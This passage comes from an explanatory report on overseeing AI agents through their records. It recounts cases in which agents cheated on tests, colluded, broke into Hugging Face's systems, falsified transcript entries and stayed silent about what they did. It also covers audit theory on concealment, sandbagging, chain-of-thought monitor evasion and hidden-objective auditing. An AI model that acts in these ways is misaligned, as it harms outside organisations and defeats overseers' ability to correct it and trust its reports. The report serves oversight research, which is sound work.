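OpenAI found other warnings after the incident, when it used AI systems to review millions of past runs, including the training of the research model. Cheating had become more common during that training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original and copied it. It received a high score, so training reinforced the behaviour. This is the problem Lang and colleagues described in theory, where a rater who sees only part of what happened rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI had the information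 to correct these scores but didn't look for it until after the incident.

### Reconstructing a crowd of agents

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. By the second visit they suspected that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

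To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

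The investigators could make this check only because the package system had stored the messages and OpenAI's testing software had separately stored the transcripts. They could compare the two records to find gaps in either. With the transcripts alone, they could not have estimated how much was missing.

The combined records show the events in some detail. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes, then assigned work to others, who passed some of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

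The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), which was too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI help.

The AI reviewers were unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face avoided this risk by using a model from a different developer, though it chose that model for other reasons.

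### What were the agents after?

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face's timeline describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for answers they could copy. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success without doing the tasks. They didn't submit the codes because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the codes they already held. Much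 of what they did next, including the attack, makes sense only in light of this false belief, which would have been hard to guess from a list of their actions alone.

The investigators had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
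| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gain shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose curiosity about the scorer for about 60 agents and interest in solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove them. The evidence favours curiosity about the scorer, but less strongly than the counts suggest, because nearly all of these agents had both motives.

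Other evidence on causes doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board. Both patterns fit the explanation that persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass.

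The logs also contain evidence about whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but most of those with doubts carried on. One of them reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack.

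### False entries and missing ones

In at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately falsified the record of a command or its result. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of whether tampering worked. They searched for subtler or larger alterations and found none, but such a search would be likely to miss a well-made false entry.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer they imagined. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring for human overseers, but an altered transcript misleads them too, even if the agent did not intend it to.

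Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success. They could edit some log files in their own workspace, but a separate system outside it kept OpenAI's transcripts. Several agents realised this and wrote that the files they could edit were probably not the ones that mattered. Keeping the log outside the agents' control seems to have protected past entries, but new entries remained vulnerable.

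The two August reports give different accounts of the extent of the tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors see logs that are different from those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

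As far as anyone can tell, ordinary technical faults removed more of the record than the agents did. Agents' workspaces sometimes reset without warning, which erased an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but they think some outside process shut the agents down.

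From the start, the investigation excluded other questions, such as how training had produced this behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could study and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The investigators found the false entries only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them, which shows the risk of relying on partial records. If they had stopped after the first 285 transcripts, as they nearly did, the published report would not have mentioned that some of the evidence was false.

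### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops Claude, to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The runs went back to April, according to Defense One (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

In each incident, Claude was doing a security exercise that involved breaking into a practice target. The exercise environment belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the environment misled the models by accident. If so, these models differ from the OpenAI agents that wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, though a list of commands alone might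 look much the same in both cases.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500, too rare to find reliably by reading a small sample. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. She would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs missed a fourth incident. The search covered only runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it left out a set that also had access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found the incident in that set. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web reports that the count was still four after Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

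The first search failed because of a wrong belief about which tests were sealed off, and the same kind of mistake had caused the incidents. An organisation that relies on its own description of its systems to choose which logs to read will tend to miss the places where that description is wrong.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case that raises a different difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's own incidents, any outside connection was a sign that something had gone wrong, so software could search for it. In the institute's test, connections were allowed, so a reviewer had to decide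 whether the model had permission for what it did with them.

### Agents that told nobody

An overseer who relied on the agents at OpenAI to report problems would not have learned about the cheating or the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human, and found between three and six. None of them alerted anyone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to tell, and didn't look for another way to report the problem.

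Agents also sometimes labelled their malicious changes in Hugging Face's systems as routine tests. The labels alone would have misled Hugging Face's staff, but the contents of the changes showed their purpose.

Nobody had asked these agents to report on one another, and nearly all of them treated it as someone else's job. They wrote explicitly about cheating and about their plans to fool the scorer, which suggests that their silence about one another was mostly not an attempt to hide things from people.

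The case doesn't show whether the agents would have answered truthfully if asked. The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't access it either. The investigators compared what agents did with what they volunteered, which is a weaker test of self-reports than checking an agent's answers to direct questions against the log of its run.

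### How long discovery took

The delays below run from the first known event to the point at which the organisation in question discovered it.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OpenAI message board | 12 May | About 26 May | August | About 2 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, found by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July | About 2 days |
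| Hugging Face break-in, traced by OpenAI to its agents | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | Late July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After the July report | About 7 months |

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, found it much faster than OpenAI, which was running the agents, even though OpenAI had far richer records, including the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face was watching for intruders, while OpenAI had no system that read these agents' transcripts for signs of trouble as they worked. Anthropic found its first three incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

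Once people looked at the logs, they reconstructed events quickly. Hugging Face needed hours, and outsiders with six days on site could explain most of what 1,200 agents had done. So people could use the records to answer many questions about what the agents did and saw, and some about why.

The logs did much less to limit the harm. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An overseer who read an accurate log the next morning would have been too late, even if she understood it at once.

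OpenAI now has AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions during tests and training, and aims for them to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. It says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI is judging the system against an incident it already understands, and the claim doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms or misses other kinds of misconduct. Staff also have to act on the alarms. Under the new rules, if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which the on-call staff decided against doing in June.

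The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so it can't show how common such incidents are. It probably also understates how long discovery takes, because undiscovered incidents have no delay to record. For example, Anthropic's January incident, which had the longest delay of all, was still unnoticed at the end of July, about half a year later, so a table made then would have left it out.

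## When is reviewing the records enough?

Reading every record of an agent's work usually costs too much, so the overseer has to choose which to read. Economists have studied this choice since 1979, when Robert Townsend published a model of "costly state verification". In the model, a borrower knows how much a project earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. Suppose the borrower owes 100. If she pays 100, the lender doesn't need to know whether the project earned 110 or 300. If she pays only 40, the lender audits her, so she can't gain by pretending the project failed. Townsend also noted that auditing a random selection of these shortfalls could be cheaper than auditing them all.

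Under a similar rule, the hospital's purchasing agent would have to buy filters at or below a reference price, and the manager would read the record only when the agent claimed that no supplier could meet that price. This would save her a lot of reading, but a cheap order of filters that don't fit would pass without review. Townsend also assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, but it may not if the agent can tamper with the evidence.

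### Auditing an agent that can hide

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drop that assumption. Their agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much to conceal the unauthorised one, for example by rewriting a command history or working through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The developer commits to random audits and sets the penalty for what they find.

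In a simplified example, which is not their model, an agent gains g by breaking a rule and loses L if caught. The evidence survives with probability s. Auditing at a rate p makes the expected penalty p × s × L, which deters the agent when p is at least g / (sL). The table uses g = 1 and L = 50 for the hospital's 300 orders a day, with twenty minutes to review each record.

| Chance that evidence survives | Audit rate needed | Reading time per day |
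|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 40% | 40 hours |
| 1% | 200%, which is impossible | None is enough |

Raising the penalty to 500 would lower the rate in the last row to 20%. So a large penalty can make up for weak evidence, but not if the agent can erase the evidence completely.

The agent may also hide more when audits become more frequent. Suppose that for a cost of 1, it can cut the chance that evidence survives from 80% to 10%. The penalty is again 50. Agents differ in how much they gain from the violation:

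| Audit rate | Agent that gains 1 | Agent that gains 2 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 1.6% |
| 10% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 1.0% |
| 25% | Obeys | Obeys | No violation to catch |

Going from 2% to 10% deters one agent and makes the other harder to catch. Gans and Holden prove a more general result, that stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that still violate conceal more, and the chance of catching them can fall. The harm they do to other people can also rise. An overseer who sees fewer violations after increasing audits therefore can't tell from that alone whether the agents are behaving better.

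In the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The developer can set a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

In the simplified example, an agent that gained 2 from a violation and lost 1 by erasing all the evidence would still gain 1 overall, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The developer would then have to make erasure harder, keep better evidence or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

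The second condition matters because an agent that knows which orders the manager will audit can follow the rules on those and break them on the rest. If finding out lowers its payoff by 0.1 and each violation raises it by 1, only an audit rate of at least 90% deters it. A bigger penalty doesn't help, since the agent never incurs it. The hospital can avoid this problem by choosing the orders to audit after the agent has finished.

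Gans and Holden apply the third condition to the attack on Hugging Face. The disqualification that the agents expected would have taken away at most their credit for the task, and stopping earned nothing. On a task that looked impossible, an agent that cheated would still have a 1% chance of credit even if the chance of disqualification were 99%, which is better than none. Giving partial credit for stopping could change this without any penalty. If stopping earned 0.2 and undetected cheating earned 1, a check that caught more than 80% of cheats would make stopping the better choice.

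Evidence of the main violation survived, so Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the size of the penalty and to a grader fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it. Their theory fits the facts well, but they fitted it to an incident they already knew about. They also assume that the agent understands the odds and responds to them correctly. Their paper is a new working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

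### What a penalty does to a trained model

A penalty in training is a low score, so Gans and Holden treat its size as a design choice. They warn that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions. After training, a threat to shut the agent down or take away a tool deters it only if it has learned to avoid such outcomes.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits while training a small language model to score well with an imperfect automated scorer. This scorer couldn't check facts and rewarded confident detail. Random audits replaced its score with one from two stronger scorers, and penalized the model if the imperfect scorer had overrated the answer by more than a set margin. The researchers varied the audit rate and the penalty but kept their product at 1. Separate judge models then compared the trained model's answers with its answers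 from before this training.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Under the simplest theory of deterrence, from the economist Gary Becker, the three audit schemes should work equally well because the expected fine is the same. In the experiment, the rare, severe audits worked barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a few answers with enormous fines, which dominated each update and made the training signal very noisy.

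Gans and Holden ask what an agent would do if it fully understood the penalty, while this experiment tests whether a model learns to respond to the penalty through training. A penalty of 50 on one run in fifty may deter an agent that understands it but teach a model very little. For training, the results favour frequent, mild audits. However, the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. They also had no way to hide evidence from an audit, so the experiment doesn't test the main difficulty in Gans and Holden's theory.

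Wang and colleagues also tried auditing answers on which two imperfect scorers disagreed strongly. The model won 73.1% of comparisons, but the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits, because the targeted scheme checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. This may be an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random auditing could be due to chance.

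### More records than readers

Even a low audit rate takes a lot of reading when agents produce enough records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack kept asking OpenAI to let their AI reviewers process more text. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and to 400 million by the final visit. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 330 tokens, so matching the final limit would take about 1.2 million people. This overstates the staff needed, because the AI reviewers may not have reached the limit and may have read the same passage many times.

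Money alone doesn't provide enough human experts. METR, which supplied two of those investigators, reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

The economist Christian Catalini expects this shortage to become widespread. GlobeNewswire's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises his model, in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of human checking stays high because people have limited time. Firms then have a reason to deploy agents that do well on visible measures such as speed, without checking the rest of their performance. The model's conclusion depends on how much of the checking people have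 to do. If AI systems can do most of it reliably, the cost of checking will fall too.

Adding readers may not help much when many agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that planning and discussion are then spread across the agents' separate records, and no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. If ten people each read one agent's log, they may all understand what they read without any of them understanding how the agents reached their decision.

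AI developers face these limits with their own coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI analysed the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI said an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving roughly 30 minutes later. Anthropic used automated filters first, and people read about thirty summaries a week.

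Both companies reviewed sessions after they ended, so a warning could arrive after someone had already added the agent's code to the company's software. Staff can still remove faulty code then, but they can't take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger.

### Whether the reviewers understand

A person can read a record and still fail to check the work. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that coding agents submit their code with an explanation of what they did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated purpose. In the filter example, a manager who first reads the agent's sentence "the cheaper filter was incompatible" may never open the specification. Over months, agents also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what looks normal. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests they write can have it too.

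In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing the people as well as the code. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible for it. The team would have to explain the work without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

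Between them, the team members must know in depth the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. They must also know the main findings well. They don't have to explain a model's internals any better than the rest of the industry can. If the team fails, it must pause that work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.

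The auditors can find a common failure by testing a sample. If a team doesn't understand one in ten contributions, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of those. If there were only one contribution that nobody understood, the audits would probably miss it.

The proposal responds to a change in how code is written and reviewed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Their own evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line fell as the amount of code rose, and the rate was far lower for automated accounts. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the code. They may comment less because the code is simple or because they discuss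 it elsewhere.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving much time on average. This supports the worry that people lose the knowledge they need to supervise AI. Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits would restore that knowledge, or how much they would delay research. A team could also understand its project well and still not know about one action that an agent took.

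### Letting AI read the records

AI systems could read the records for human overseers. Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on transcripts that METR had collected from agents doing software and research tasks, which people had labelled for misconduct. With false alarms allowed on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging. Every AI reviewer caught one model that had rewritten the function that scored its program so that every submission would pass.

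Suppose three of the hospital's 300 daily orders break a rule, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the bad orders but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Each day it would flag about 2.4 bad orders and 15 good ones. Checking them all would take the manager nearly six hours, and about one flag in seven would be a real violation. If she spent the same time on orders chosen at random, she would find a bad one about once every six days. With the AI reviewer, she would find about fourteen times as many violations in the same time, but it would still miss three every five days.

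False alarms become a much bigger problem when misconduct is rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that mattered. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would also have flagged about 7,000 innocent runs. Checking those at twenty minutes each would take over 2,300 hours.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that responds to a penalty by redesigning its harmful conduct, so the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, better monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm. When people have to review the cases that AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors. A developer whose agent finds a new way to cheat after every round of retraining would have a similar stream of flagged cases to review.

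Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers aren't yet good enough where an overseer must catch nearly every violation, but are very useful for estimating how common violations are. If the hospital's reviewer flags 6% of orders and has the error rates above, the true share of bad orders is (6 − 5) / (80 − 5), or about 1.3%. But if its real false alarm rate on these orders is 5.5% rather than 5%, the estimate drops to about 0.7%. So the manager still has to check some orders herself to find out how often the reviewer is wrong.

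The labels also limit what the test can show. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to do badly, and the researchers then removed that instruction from the transcript. A model that hid its ability without being told to might be harder to catch, and the results would not include misconduct that both people and AI missed.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of tokens AI review uses. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that runs a full review only when something in the record triggers it. In two simulated groups of agents, this method detected the harmful actions with more than 80% fewer tokens. But the reviewing model sometimes refused to read a record because of its harmful content, and the researchers counted a refusal as a detection. In tests of this method, 14 of 59 detections depended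 on a refusal alone. A refusal can be a useful alarm, but it doesn't show the overseer what the agent did. Hall and Thompson had to leave two of Anthropic's newer models out of their test because both refused the task.

A reviewer can also read each run once and write a shorter ledger of facts, which other systems then check against many rules. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) recommends keeping the original records too, because every later check would miss any fact left out of the ledger.

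Leading developers already routinely use AI to monitor agents, but they may not routinely use scalable oversight methods such as debate. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading developer using these methods in production. Companies don't disclose everything they do, so some may be using them. Still, outsiders who want to know whether a company's AI reviewer can be trusted have to test that reviewer directly.

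In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Companies can fix these weaknesses, but each test covers only the monitor and agents in use at the time. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI note that when a company introduces a new model, the monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

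## Can records of reasoning and model internals show why an agent acted?

A log of every step of the filter purchase doesn't show why the agent declined the $9 offer. Two other records come closer to showing its reasons. One is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The other is a recording of the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output.

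### Why models think on paper

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write a token. To build further on a result from a late layer, it has to write that result into the text, which then goes back in at the first layer.

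*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write from human language. About 40 researchers wrote the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to. An agent would probably need written steps to find the cheapest way to buy forty parts from twelve suppliers with volume discounts. It would not need them to choose between a $9 filter and a $12 filter, so the agent may never have written down its real reason for declining the cheaper one.

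A model's written reasoning still often reveals why it acted. Developers who reward a model only for its final answers put less pressure on its reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote openly about hacking a test, and one that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' written reasoning that they falsely believed a scorer existed.

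### Hints that models use and don't mention

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by putting hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer left in the metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

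Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In those cases, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Three methods gave rates up to 12.9 points apart for the same 10,276 cases, because it isn't always clear whether a passing remark about a hint counts as admitting its influence. The larger difference between reasoning texts and final answers matters more for record-keeping. By a keyword count, models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a hospital that stores only the agent's closing explanation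 would lose most of the admissions.

If an agent's reasoning mentions an influence, that is better evidence that the influence affected the agent than silence is evidence that it didn't. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that hidden text on the supplier's page steered the agent, and then finds no mention of such text in its reasoning. If models mention that kind of influence 25% of the time when it occurs, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If they mention it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. She would need to know the rate for her own agent on purchases like this one, and rates measured on quiz questions are a poor guide to it.

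Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it on ordinary questions, for example by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test, but not perfectly.

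### Enough to catch misconduct

A manager needs the text to contain enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong, not a complete account of the agent's computation. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two parts of it: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Chains of thought can fail to mention a hint the model used on a quiz and still be good enough to expose a plan that takes many steps.

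Korbak and colleagues warned that this property is fragile. Models may drift from readable English as developers train them more heavily on results alone. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide its intent. New designs might let models do long reasoning in their activations without writing it down.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

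*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's description of two test conditions. Testers either left Astra's behaviour towards the monitor alone or gave it an incentive to evade the monitor. With that incentive, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would include declining a supplier's offer.

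OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

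Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times, letting it do more work before it writes anything. This design also worried the safety experts Fortune spoke to. They worried more about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps than about Astra itself becoming harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

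### A full recording of the numbers

Whoever runs a model can record every activation, including those behind reasoning that the model never writes down. Suppose a model has 80 layers and passes 8,000 numbers from each layer to the next. It then produces 640,000 numbers for every token, or 6.4 billion for a run of 10,000 tokens. In this example of Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding, the recording would be complete, but the manager would learn nothing from it because no single number means "late delivery".

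Researchers use several tools to make a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, readable. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into a smaller set of active "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics. To test whether such tools reveal a model's aims, researchers need a model whose aims they already know, so they plant an objective in one and ask auditors to find it.

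Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In training, software called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The game tested both access to the model's internals and access through queries alone, and three of the four teams found the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI agents later uncovered a planted goal too.

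A replication of the experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model in a similar way. Two querying methods that had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model almost never worked on the new one. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that activated when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers don't know whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

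### How often auditors succeed

Two later projects measured success rates on a wider range of planted secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third answered questions as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor.

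The best methods used only text. They made the model continue from an opening that invited disclosure, and the auditor then succeeded over 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. (Random guessing would get the gender right half the time.) Nearly every method failed on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly. Methods that used activations usually helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active when it refuses. The same would apply if the manager asked the purchasing agent about the $9 offer a week later and recorded its activations as it answered, so the useful recording would be the one made when the agent declined the offer.

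For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator studied each model, made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
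| Conversation and the best text-based tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the investigation because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. Other tools that used model internals helped on the easier models but tended to hurt on those with the strongest training against confession. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

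The investigator also made poor use of the evidence it had. One model wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it had seen. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

All these rates come from planted secrets, usually added in a short burst of extra training. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an earlier draft, where they had trained two models on such narrow data that methods based on activations looked unrealistically good. An aim that developed gradually over a model's whole training might be spread more widely and be harder to find. Researchers can't measure success on natural secrets in the same way, because they have no list of those secrets to check guesses against.

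### Words the model never writes

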